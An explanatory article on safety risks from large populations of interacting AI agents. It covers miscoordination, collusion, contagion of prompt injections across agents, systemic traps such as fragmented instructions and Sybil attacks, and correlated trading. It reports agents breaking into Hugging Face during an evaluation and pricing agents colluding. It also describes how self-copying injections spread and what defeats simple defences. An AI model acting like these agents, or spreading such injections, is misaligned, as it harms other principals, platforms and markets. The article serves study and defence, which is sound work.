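# Safety risks from large populations of interacting AI agents, and the simulation research funded to study them

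## What an agent population is and why its safety is a separate question

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. As Newport describes in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the program around the model runs in a loop. It sends the model an account of what has happened so far, requests the next action, carries out that action, and repeats. An agent that books a holiday may go through this loop dozens of times as it searches, compares prices, fills in a form and reads the confirmation. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

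An agent population consists of all the agents that can affect one another through a shared environment, such as a marketplace, a booking site, a road or a store of shared code. Two agents that never communicate still belong to the same population if one can take the last seat that the other wanted. The safety of a population is a separate question because interaction can cause harm that no test of a single agent would have revealed. The standard survey of such harms, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives two reasons why researchers neglected the subject for so long: groups of advanced agents were rare, and single agents already posed unsolved problems.

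### Teams and open systems

Most groups of agents in use today have one owner. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes a typical team that writes a financial report. One agent coordinates, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue figures from the filings, a fourth runs code to find trends, and the coordinator then writes the summary. The owner of such a team picks the agents, gives them goals that fit together, can read the logs and can switch everything off.

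In a multi-principal system, the interacting agents serve different principals, so nobody controls all of them. A person who sends an agent into such a system generally cannot inspect or stop the other agents, and may not know how many there are. A single owner can give every agent in a team the same objective, but agents with different principals usually have some reason to cooperate and some reason to compete. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) adds that each principal authorises its own agent's bargains, but no principal authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge when thousands of agents bargain.

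Two technical standards make it easier for agents to interact. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives an agent a uniform way to reach outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets an agent find other agents, learn what they can do and hand them tasks, even if a different company built them. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards let a network of agents find and combine skills. They see this as a step towards what they call patchwork AGI, general intelligence that arises from a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone.

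### How many agents there are

The available counts of deployed agents are rough. IDC, a market research firm, puts the number of active agents worldwide at 28.6 million in 2025 and expects 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion in 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (July 2026). The figures come from an IDC report on "daily active agents", a measure of how many agents take part in business processes and complete tasks each day. The measure was proposed by Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu, which has an interest in large numbers. For China alone, TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives a figure of 4.95 million active agents in 2026. The two counts may use different definitions of "active", so they can't be used to calculate China's share of the world total.

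Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, estimate how many agents the hardware could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and calculate how many sessions the resulting chips could serve at once. They estimate tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. The actual number running could be lower, because nobody knows whether there will be enough demand to use all of this capacity.

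No published figure appears to exist for how often agents deal with agents that have a different owner, which is the number that matters most here. The closest substitute is a judgement in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which announces a joint funding call for research on multi-agent systems. It says that most current cases are teams run by a single actor, and that more complex ecosystems of agents with different owners are only beginning to appear. The funders have a reason to stress the trend, but their description of the present is modest, and it implies that there has been little chance to observe such ecosystems so far.

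### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by asking whether the agents share a goal and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to choose compatible actions. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. This shows that agents can each follow their own rules correctly and still block an ambulance. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

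Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to cover cases where agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for any. They cite a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024), who gave 15 language models shared resources to manage, such as fish in a lake. Even the most advanced of these models, which are now old, kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

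Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents cooperate when they should compete and harm others by doing so. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Assad and colleagues (2020) took this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

The survey also lists seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can cause miscoordination, conflict or collusion largely regardless of the agents' goals.

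| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that the other does not | A seller's agent cannot prove that a used car is sound, so the buyer's agent turns down a good deal |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their links alter how the whole group behaves | Many agents run on the same underlying model, and one flaw in it makes them all fail together |
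| Selection pressures | Training and customers' choices favour some dispositions over others | Firms keep whichever negotiating agent beats its rivals, and aggressive agents multiply |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology textbook to about $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they bind themselves too rigidly | The Soviet Perimeter system was there to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership could no longer act, with little chance of calling it off |
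| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents create new ways to attack and new things to attack | Jones and colleagues (2024) obtained vulnerable code 43% of the time by splitting the work between two models, against under 3% with one model |

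Hammond and colleagues warn that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. The evidence is also uneven. Some rows draw on real events in financial markets, while emergent agency is the only factor without a case study in the survey, and they call their discussion of it speculative. Even so, the scheme is now widely used. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many earlier lists of AI risks, includes the same failure modes and factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also relies on the scheme, and concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures.

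### A worked example: the restaurant tables

In one deliberately low-stakes case from the survey, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. A milder version with numbers lets us follow the harm step by step.

Suppose a city has 1,200 restaurant tables available on a Friday evening, and 1,000 people each ask their own agent to find one. There are enough tables for everybody. Each agent has learned that its user tends to change plans at the last minute, so it provisionally holds three tables and will release two once the user has chosen. Holding is free and the booking site allows it. The agents arrive one after another, so the first 400 hold all 1,200 tables (400 × 3) and the remaining 600 users get none.

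More generally, with T tables and N agents that each hold h tables, the number of users served is the smaller of N and T/h. With 1,200 tables and 1,000 agents, all 1,000 users eat if each agent holds one table, 600 eat if each holds two, and 400 eat if each holds three.

It is hard to blame any one agent. Each of the first 400 did what its user wanted, deceived nobody, kept to the site's rules and could not see how many others were coming. If one of them had held a single table, the next agent in line would have taken the two it left, and 599 users would have gone without instead of 600. Its own user would have lost a choice of restaurants for the sake of one stranger. Testing one agent, or even a few hundred, would not have revealed the problem either, because up to 400 agents can each hold three of the 1,200 tables and give two back without any user being turned away.

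The outcome is wasteful as well as unfair. The 400 lucky users need only 400 tables. If their agents release the other 800 too late, those tables stand empty while 600 people who wanted one stay at home, which makes this a conflict in the sense of Hammond and colleagues. If the agents release them early enough, and the other agents are still looking, everyone gets a table. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how long the booking site lets a hold last, which is a property of the site rather than of any agent.

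*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formalizes the same pattern as "competitive resource overreach", using an example in which overuse destroys part of the resource. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. If their requests total more than 20, the server multiplies each request by the square of 20 divided by the total. When every agent asks for 8 units, the total is 40 and each receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2, half of what each would have received if all had asked for 4. But an agent gets more by asking for 8 than for 4, whether the others all ask for 4 or all ask for 8. If the other four ask for 4 each, it gets about 5.6 by asking for 8 and 4 by asking for 4. If they ask for 8 each, it gets 2 by asking for 8 and about 1.2 by asking for 4.

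### Whether aligning each agent is enough

Aligning an AI system means making it act according to the values and preferences of its principal. Most AI safety research tries to align one system at a time. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that this will not be enough once agents share an environment, and they give two separate reasons.

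First, a collection of aligned agents need not add up to an aligned collective. In the restaurant case, all 1,000 agents were loyal and 600 people still went without dinner. Second, no open environment will ever contain only aligned agents. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back with empty holds, while ten carry on and return with a full catch, which gives the other ninety a reason to carry on next time. Human captains face laws, fines and the opinion of the harbour, but agents so far face little of the kind. The parable is not evidence about software, but the mechanism is familiar from markets in which careful sellers bear a cost that careless ones avoid. Bariach and Law still call work on single models essential, and they expect an environment with more safe agents to be safer on the whole.

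A serious counterargument is that a population of agents can be dangerous simply because each of its members is. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many commentators treated the event as the arrival of dangerous swarms. A participant in the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* disagreed, arguing that group dynamics played no part. Every agent in the attack, the participant argued, cared more about reaching its goal than about obeying the law or avoiding damage: "it was just what each individual wanted." On this view, fixing that fault in the model would make the swarm harmless.

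The view in the forum comment also has support from stronger sources, including the survey by Hammond and colleagues. They expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Several of their examples also depend on a defect in one agent. The 43% success rate in the table, for example, required a model whose safeguards someone had already removed. If most agents still work in teams with one owner, most recorded failures will be failures of models, which their developers can correct. A funder with a limited budget could reasonably decide to fund better models first.

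This account of the Hugging Face attack is at least half right. In *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli points out that the agents shared a message board, which made what one agent found available to all of them. That explains why the attack was so effective, but not why the agents were willing to attack, and agents unwilling to break in would have had no use for the board.

The objection is weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that better models remove the causes of failure. They probably do remove the causes of miscoordination. But when principals want different things, Hammond and colleagues expect that greater capability may make outcomes worse, because an agent that is better at pursuing its principal's interest is also better at competing (a faster booking agent takes its three tables sooner) or colluding.

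Few experiments have tested this. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete repeatedly for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Each agent's model received only the number of recent attempts, and the agent then tried for the resource or held back. Johnson compared increasingly sophisticated populations, from identical agents that flipped a weighted coin to mixed models that learned from experience and formed groups. The coin-flippers overloaded the resource least when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, but the sophisticated populations did best when it could serve more, with almost no overload. When the resource could serve only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, though that population's best-placed members still won 84% of the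 time.

The study supports the reply less firmly than its title suggests. The models are tiny and years out of date, Johnson wrote the rules for learning and grouping by hand, and the coin-flippers had odds that exactly matched the capacity, which nobody arranges for an open population. Johnson also briefly reports a more relevant experiment, in which Mori and colleagues put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game and found that the larger models did worse than the small ones. This is a single result, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Agents can also create scarcity themselves. The city in the restaurant example had 1.2 tables per agent, but ran short because agents habitually held three each.

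Much of the disagreement is about what "better" means. If a better agent is one that serves its own user better, then better agents won't help the 600 people without a table. An agent that also considers strangers might hold only one table, but it would first have to know that the town was running short. Its user would then have less choice than a neighbour whose agent held three. Customers who notice will prefer the neighbour's agent, which puts the considerate agent's developer in the same position as the ninety boats. A booking site that allowed each diner one hold at a time would seat all 1,000, whatever their agents were like.

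## How malicious instructions and errors spread between agents

The booking agents in the restaurant example never read anything that another agent had written. Many agents do, because their work involves reading messages, documents and web pages, so harm can also spread through what they read. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably tell them apart. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security. In a prompt injection attack, somebody exploits this failure by placing text where an agent will read it and obey it as an instruction.

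### From one agent to the next

Most prompt injections don't spread beyond the agent that reads them. An injection spreads only if it also gets the agent to reproduce it somewhere other agents will read it.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The assistant obeys the instruction and saves it to memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. A week later Alice asks for a handover document, and the assistant copies the instruction into that too. Alice shares the document with Bob, whose assistant reads it, saves the instruction, and will copy it into whatever Bob asks for next. The instruction spreads this way without the two assistants exchanging a message.

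Any step in this chain can fail. An assistant may ignore the instruction, fail to save it, or leave it out of the next document, and Bob may never open the file. But even if Alice wipes her assistant's memory, the instruction remains in the handover document in Bob's folder, and her assistant will pick it up again if she asks it to revise that document.

### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe contagion by the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of others that one infected individual infects while nearly everybody else is still healthy. For agents it can be written as

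R0 = c × p × d

where c is the number of agents that read a compromised agent's output each day, p is the chance that each reading compromises the reader, and d is the number of days until somebody cleans the compromised agent. With 20 readers a day, a 2% chance each time and five days until cleaning, R0 = 20 × 0.02 × 5 = 2. Each compromised agent produces two more, those produce four, and the outbreak grows. (If the same 20 agents do the reading every day, the figure is nearer 1.9, because the instruction can't compromise the same agent twice.) A filter that stops 60% of transmissions cuts R0 to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Ten compromised agents then produce eight, the eight produce about six, and the outbreak dies out.

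A filter that stops a fraction f of transmissions reduces the average number of agents each compromised agent infects from R0 to R0 × (1 − f). The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, so f must exceed 1 − 1/R0, which is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 75% for an R0 of 4. The same threshold applies to making a randomly chosen fraction f of agents immune, because that fraction of transmissions then reaches agents that can't be infected. If agents can catch the instruction again after cleaning, 1 − 1/R0 is also the share of the population that stays infected in the long run, because at that level each infected agent infects an average of one healthy agent before it is cleaned.

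The earlier calculation assumes that agents are equally well connected. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 agents each read 10 others a day and have 10 readers, while the remaining 100 each read 110 and have 110 readers. The average agent still has 20 readers. But the 100 busier agents do 11,000 of the 20,000 daily readings, so they will make up 55% of newly compromised agents, who will have an average of 0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 10 = 65 readers. R0 is therefore 65 × 0.02 × 5 = 6.5, and the filter that ended the earlier outbreak only reduces it to 2.6.

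The concentration also helps a defender who knows which agents are busy. If those 100 agents were immune, each of the others would have an average of only 4.5 readers who could be infected, and R0 would be 0.45. Immunising 100 agents at random would leave R0 at about 5.9.

### The first demonstrations

Two experiments from 2024 showed that such chains were possible in models that are now several generations old. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built small applications in which one agent read an email, PDF or web page and passed its work along a chain of others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer. Using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, they compared an injection that copied itself with one that didn't. When each agent saw only part of the preceding conversation, the version without copying rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version spread further down the chain,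 although its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising the attack, but once compromised it copied and carried out the instructions more accurately. Overall, the attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o.

They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that chatted in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The infection grew slowly, then fast, then levelled off as healthy agents ran out. It reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in the 10-agent town and by about turn 11 in the 50-agent town. The spread depended on a weakness in the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved only its three most relevant, recent and important memories, and the injected text manipulated the model that rated importance into scoring it 10 out of 10. Without that manipulation it scored about 2, and the infection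 died out within a few turns.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that spreads through an image instead of text. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that can process images, and chatted in random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other about it, and the other added the image to its own album. The researchers computed faint changes to one image that made agents choose it whatever the topic and then produce harmful text. After 24 rounds, nearly all of the 256 agents were doing both. Ordinary text injections, tested for comparison, infected no agents.

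The mathematics of *Agent Smith* fits the formula above. An infected agent asks the questions in half of all rounds, so c is ½. Each time it asks, it passes the picture on with probability β. It loses the picture with probability γ each round, so the average infection lasts 1/γ rounds and R0 is β/(2γ). Gu and colleagues prove that the infection disappears if β is at most 2γ and otherwise settles at 1 − 2γ/β of the population, which equals 1 − 1/R0. In one configuration, they shortened infections by shrinking the album from ten pictures to two, which reduced the share of agents producing harmful text at round 16 from 89% to 56%.

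The best-known result from this work is a simulation of a million agents, almost all of them infected before round 32. To save computing time, the researchers began with the malicious picture in 1,024 agents' albums. This shortcut matters little, because by their formula, starting from one album would have taken only about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions. Two other features of the setup matter much more. The agents had no task except to chat, and the attackers had optimized the picture against the same models the agents ran on.

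### Tests on newer models

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests the route through Alice's and Bob's files. The researchers wrote 36 scenarios, such as a customer support desk or a group of friends planning a party, in which 3 to 12 people ask their own assistants to read, write and edit documents. The assistants had private memories, couldn't contact one another, and ran in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, with its default settings. One document in each scenario contained an attack, whose aim ranged from planting a false preference (the user likes a certain soft drink) to making the assistant run the attacker's software. Three larger scenarios had 30 people and three infected documents.

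| Model | Assistants infected, small groups | Runs in which the chain reached a fourth assistant | Assistants infected, groups of 30 | New infections per early case | Cost of model calls to find a working attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% | 1.3 | $199 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% | 2.1 | $33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% | 1.6 | $2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% | 1.6 | $89 |

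At these reproduction numbers, a filter would have had to stop between a quarter and a little over half of transmissions. The reproduction numbers are rough because they rest on three runs and at most 30 early infections per model, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6.

In the experiment, a clean assistant that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far above the 2% in the worked example. But most documents that clean assistants read were harmless, which limited growth to about one new infection every two time steps in the larger groups. Transmission was uneven. In the groups of 30, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. One widely shared document kept infecting new readers for 41 time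 steps after its author wrote it.

The headline numbers come from experiments that favoured the attacker. Infected assistants sent their documents to the attacker's server, which restored the injected text to its full wording each time. The researchers also tried an attack without a server on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By a stricter count of infection, it infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs and reached a third of the assistants in 12%. The main reason for the decline was that assistants with the instruction in memory left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step and about 65% at the next two.

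Finding an attack that worked took 4,002 trial runs on GPT-5.6 Luna and 109 on GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers gave up the search on Grok 4.6, the only model they class as frontier, after 571 trials, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about a fifth of the time. They conclude that stronger models make an attack more expensive but don't rule it out. That is plausible given these trial counts, which leave out the cost of the AI agent that did the searching, but nobody has yet completed the search on a frontier model.

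In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reach a calmer conclusion, judging the risk to be "real but currently limited". They studied how ideas spread by open persuasion in teams of six coding agents working on a shared project. One agent began with a belief and an urge to pass it on. The researchers had developed these over many generations by having a model rewrite the most contagious versions. Concern for whales spread readily. A belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few beliefs got through when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost entirely immune.

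The two results are compatible. An ideology is easier for an agent to recognise as foreign to its work than an instruction disguised as an office routine, and OpenClaw's default settings included no warning or screening. I expect a warning would also help against disguised instructions, but less. Simple defences have failed before once attackers adapted to them. Lee and Tiwari found that marking text from other agents with a special symbol stopped every attack, but when they altered the attack to neutralise the symbol, 76% got through. Combining the marking with a label that named the sending agent stopped all of them again. Guan and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of adaptive worms, which are self-spreading attacks that adjust to the systems they reach.

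Other figures are projections. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that every agent interacts with five others in each cycle, and multiplies five by the success rates measured in its tests, 40% for Kimi-K2.5 and 84% for Minimax-M2.5. This gives 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per cycle, without accounting for how long an infection lasts. If operators clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, the model predicts that about 95% of a population running on Kimi-K2.5 would be infected at any time. If they clean half, the same equations give 37%. These numbers depend on every agent meeting five others in every cycle, and the documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* circulated far less freely than that.

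Only *Agent Smith* has tested more than 50 agents, and it used a model that nobody would deploy now. The experiments described here on recent models all used 30 agents or fewer. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, all the assistants in a scenario ran on the same model, and the attack was tuned to it. A real population contains many models, and an attack tuned to one may fail on another. *Agent Smith* infected a population split evenly between two models, but with an image tuned to both. Groups of 30 run out of healthy agents within a few dozen steps, so they can't show whether an infection would persist for months in a large population.

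There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's models. According to the report, they spread through emails, files and Slack messages but had no effect beyond simulated tools. Injections aimed at agents have also appeared on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

### Attacks on the population as a whole

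An attacker can exploit many agents at once instead of infecting them one by one. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) classifies content designed to mislead or exploit visiting agents. Most of its categories concern a single agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions. Another category, systemic traps, includes five types that exploit how many agents react to the same environment.

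In a congestion trap, an attacker broadcasts a signal that sends similar agents after the same scarce resource at once. In the restaurant example, a forged notice that one restaurant had just released its best tables would be enough. No agent would have to disobey its user, and a check for injected instructions would find none. An interdependence cascade also begins with false information, such as a fabricated financial report, but the damage comes from agents reacting to one another's reactions. In a tacit collusion trap, the attacker plants a public signal that competing agents can use to coordinate, for example on prices, without exchanging messages.

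In a compositional fragment trap, an attacker splits a harmful instruction into pieces that look innocent and places them in separate sources, such as a web page, an email and a calendar entry. Different agents read the pieces, each piece passes inspection, and the instruction becomes complete only when the agents combine their findings. In a Sybil attack, one person runs many fake agents that pose as independent participants. Researchers have used fake drivers to make navigation apps show nonexistent traffic jams, and Cui and Du (2025) found that simulated fake agents could push a group of language models towards a wrong consensus.

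Franklin wrote on X that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. The paper itself is more cautious, and its wording is the better guide. It describes systemic traps as a "more theoretical" threat that the researchers expect to emerge as agent economies grow, and fragment traps as more hypothetical still. Much of its evidence for systemic traps comes from stock markets, traffic apps and simple learning programs. *Agent Smith* is the main demonstration with agents built on language models, and it shows only contagion, one of the ways a cascade could start.

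Defences inside a single organisation look more promising. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four changes to the architecture of a six-agent system cut the success rate of 14 kinds of injection from 31.2% to 4.2%. If a whole population achieved the same reduction in p, R0 would fall by 87%, and only an outbreak whose R0 was above about 7.4 before the reduction would keep growing. But nobody can make such changes to every agent in a population with thousands of owners, as a single organisation can with its own agents.

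### Errors without an attacker

False information also spreads by accident. One agent misreads a figure, the next builds on it, and a third acts on the result. Unlike an injection, an innocent error contains no instruction to copy itself, so it spreads only to agents whose work uses it. But a security filter has nothing malicious to detect, and safety training doesn't teach a model to reject a factual mistake such as a wrong delivery date.

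Small error rates add up along a chain of delegation. If each hand-off has a 2% chance of introducing an uncorrected mistake, a task with 20 hand-offs has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of ending with at least one. Halving the rate per hand-off reduces this to 18%. A mistake by a coordinator that briefs eight other agents can spoil all eight results, whereas one by the last agent in a chain spoils only its own.

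*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a project by Microsoft and LMU Munich, describes 13 ways teams of agents inside a company can go wrong. Several involve information that changes as agents pass it along. A claim's meaning or status can drift. Suppose a research agent notes that a supplier may raise its prices, a summary drops the "may", and a purchasing agent places an early order. Evidence can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. In what the researchers call false corroboration, several agents repeat a claim from the same source, and another agent counts them as independent confirmation. When agents delegate work, each may also assume that another has checked it.

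An error of this kind can occur without any false statement. The main example in *EAIR* is a customer who receives compensation from several service agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company policy caps compensation at $100 per customer and allows each agent to grant $40. If the support, retention and billing agents each grant $40, every payment is within the agent's limit, but the total of $120 exceeds the cap. The customer is satisfied, so a test that checked only task completion would record a success. Ma and colleagues therefore record task completion separately from interaction failures. They count a failure only if they can identify from the logs where agents interacted, how that interaction contributed, and which company rule it broke. In experiments with five simulated workflows, such failures recurred across the models and conditions they tried.

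Researchers appear to have measured the spread of attacks much more than the spread of innocent errors. Xu and colleagues, who mapped the research up to 2025, describe work on interactions between agents as largely exploratory. The closest numbers for errors come from attack experiments. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants ended up holding the attacker's goal, often just a false belief or preference, but only 71% still held a usable version of the instruction to spread it. This suggests that a false claim can stay in memory after the instruction to spread it has become unusable. The result probably overstates the danger from ordinary mistakes, because the attack told assistants to save the claim.

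Franklin and colleagues cite experiments by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), who passed stories along chains of language models and found that negative, threatening and stereotypical details were the most likely to survive retelling. If newer models behave similarly, a false report that a supplier is bankrupt would spread further than a false report that it is financially sound.

When one company runs all the agents, it can trace an error afterwards. *EAIR* includes an auditing agent that reads the full log of a workflow, finds the hand-off where the failure arose and specifies a repair, which the researchers test by running the workflow again. In a multi-principal system, different owners hold different parts of that log. A company that acted on a false figure may know which agent supplied it, but not where that agent got it or who else has received it.

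## How trading agents can destabilise markets or collude

Trading agents can jointly cause harm even if they never read each other's messages, because every trade moves the price and every agent watches it. They may therefore all sell at the same moment, react to price falls that they caused themselves, or keep prices high by learning not to undercut each other.

### Correlated decisions

In a large market, individual traders' mistakes mostly cancel out, but only if they are independent. One trader buys for a bad reason while another sells for a bad reason, and the price barely moves.

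Let σ be the standard deviation of one agent's action, a measure of how far it typically strays from what is expected. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' actions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The standard deviation of the average action of N agents is then

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Each agent's action can be split into a part that all agents share, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and a private part, which accounts for the rest. Averaging over N agents divides the variance of the private part by N but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged.

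With a million independent agents, the formula gives 0.001σ. With a correlation of 0.1, it gives about 0.316σ, more than 300 times as much. If each agent buys or sells one share at random, a million independent agents will typically leave an imbalance of about 1,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.1, the typical imbalance is about 316,000 shares, the same as for ten independent traders dealing in 100,000 shares each. Adding more agents would barely lower the 0.316σ, because the shared part of their behaviour doesn't average out.

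Trading agents built on a few base models may act alike for several reasons. Two agents on the same model have the same blind spots. Rival companies train their models on much of the same public text and refine them in similar ways, and agents that trade the same shares tend to read the same news. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But models from the same company agreed more than others did, and so did pairs of highly accurate models, even from different companies.

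Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remainders were more strongly correlated among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The part shared across models accounted for 0.010 of a total variance of 0.021, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.5. The link with capability is less certain than the correlation itself, because it rests on 21 overlapping pairs of only seven models.

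Studies of real forecasts report even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even independent forecasters would show some correlation. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, mostly in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously advised buying at least 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, making the three models equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones. However, Zhang did not count advice to hold as a call, so the 95% figure leaves out days when any model advised holding, and DeepSeek advised selling in 27% of all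 its calls.

Even in a market where traders use several AI models, one model can account for most of the orders. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) describes a simulated market with 15 agents, five from each of three model families. Adding explanatory wording to news of layoffs raised the share of orders from agents running on Mistral's model from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they remained a third of the agents. A regulator who tracked only which models firms had installed would not have detected this shift.

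Correlated trading does no harm when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one share whose true value changed twice, and had language-model agents replace traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as more agents took part. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were agents, the pricing error was five to seven times its level with random traders. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment tested their obedience as well as their judgement.

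Trading agents that reason in the same way will make similar trades even if they don't copy each other. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. But it also cites a test in which models copied analysts' ratings.

### Feedback at machine speed

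A burst of correlated selling can set off another. Suppose every 1% fall in the price leads agents to sell enough to lower it by a further r%. The second fall then causes a third of r²%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r)% if r is less than 1. The total is 2% if r is 0.5 and 10% if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until the agents have nothing left to sell or somebody else buys. People who think the price is too low would normally buy, but they need time to notice and decide, and the agents can go through many rounds of selling before they do.

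The best-documented precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which involved ordinary trading software. US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Ross and colleagues note that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. A joint inquiry by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, attributed a leading role to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts for an investment company. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, while other buyers withdrew. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

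Several differences limit the comparison with today's agents. The selling program ignored price, while an agent built on a language model may detect that a share has become far too cheap and buy it. Such an agent is also much slower than high-frequency software, because a model usually needs seconds to reach a decision. A false headline could reach every agent that reads the news, but it would not have affected a program that tracked only volume. Thousands of agents may also run on one model, whereas different firms wrote the programs of 2010 for different purposes.

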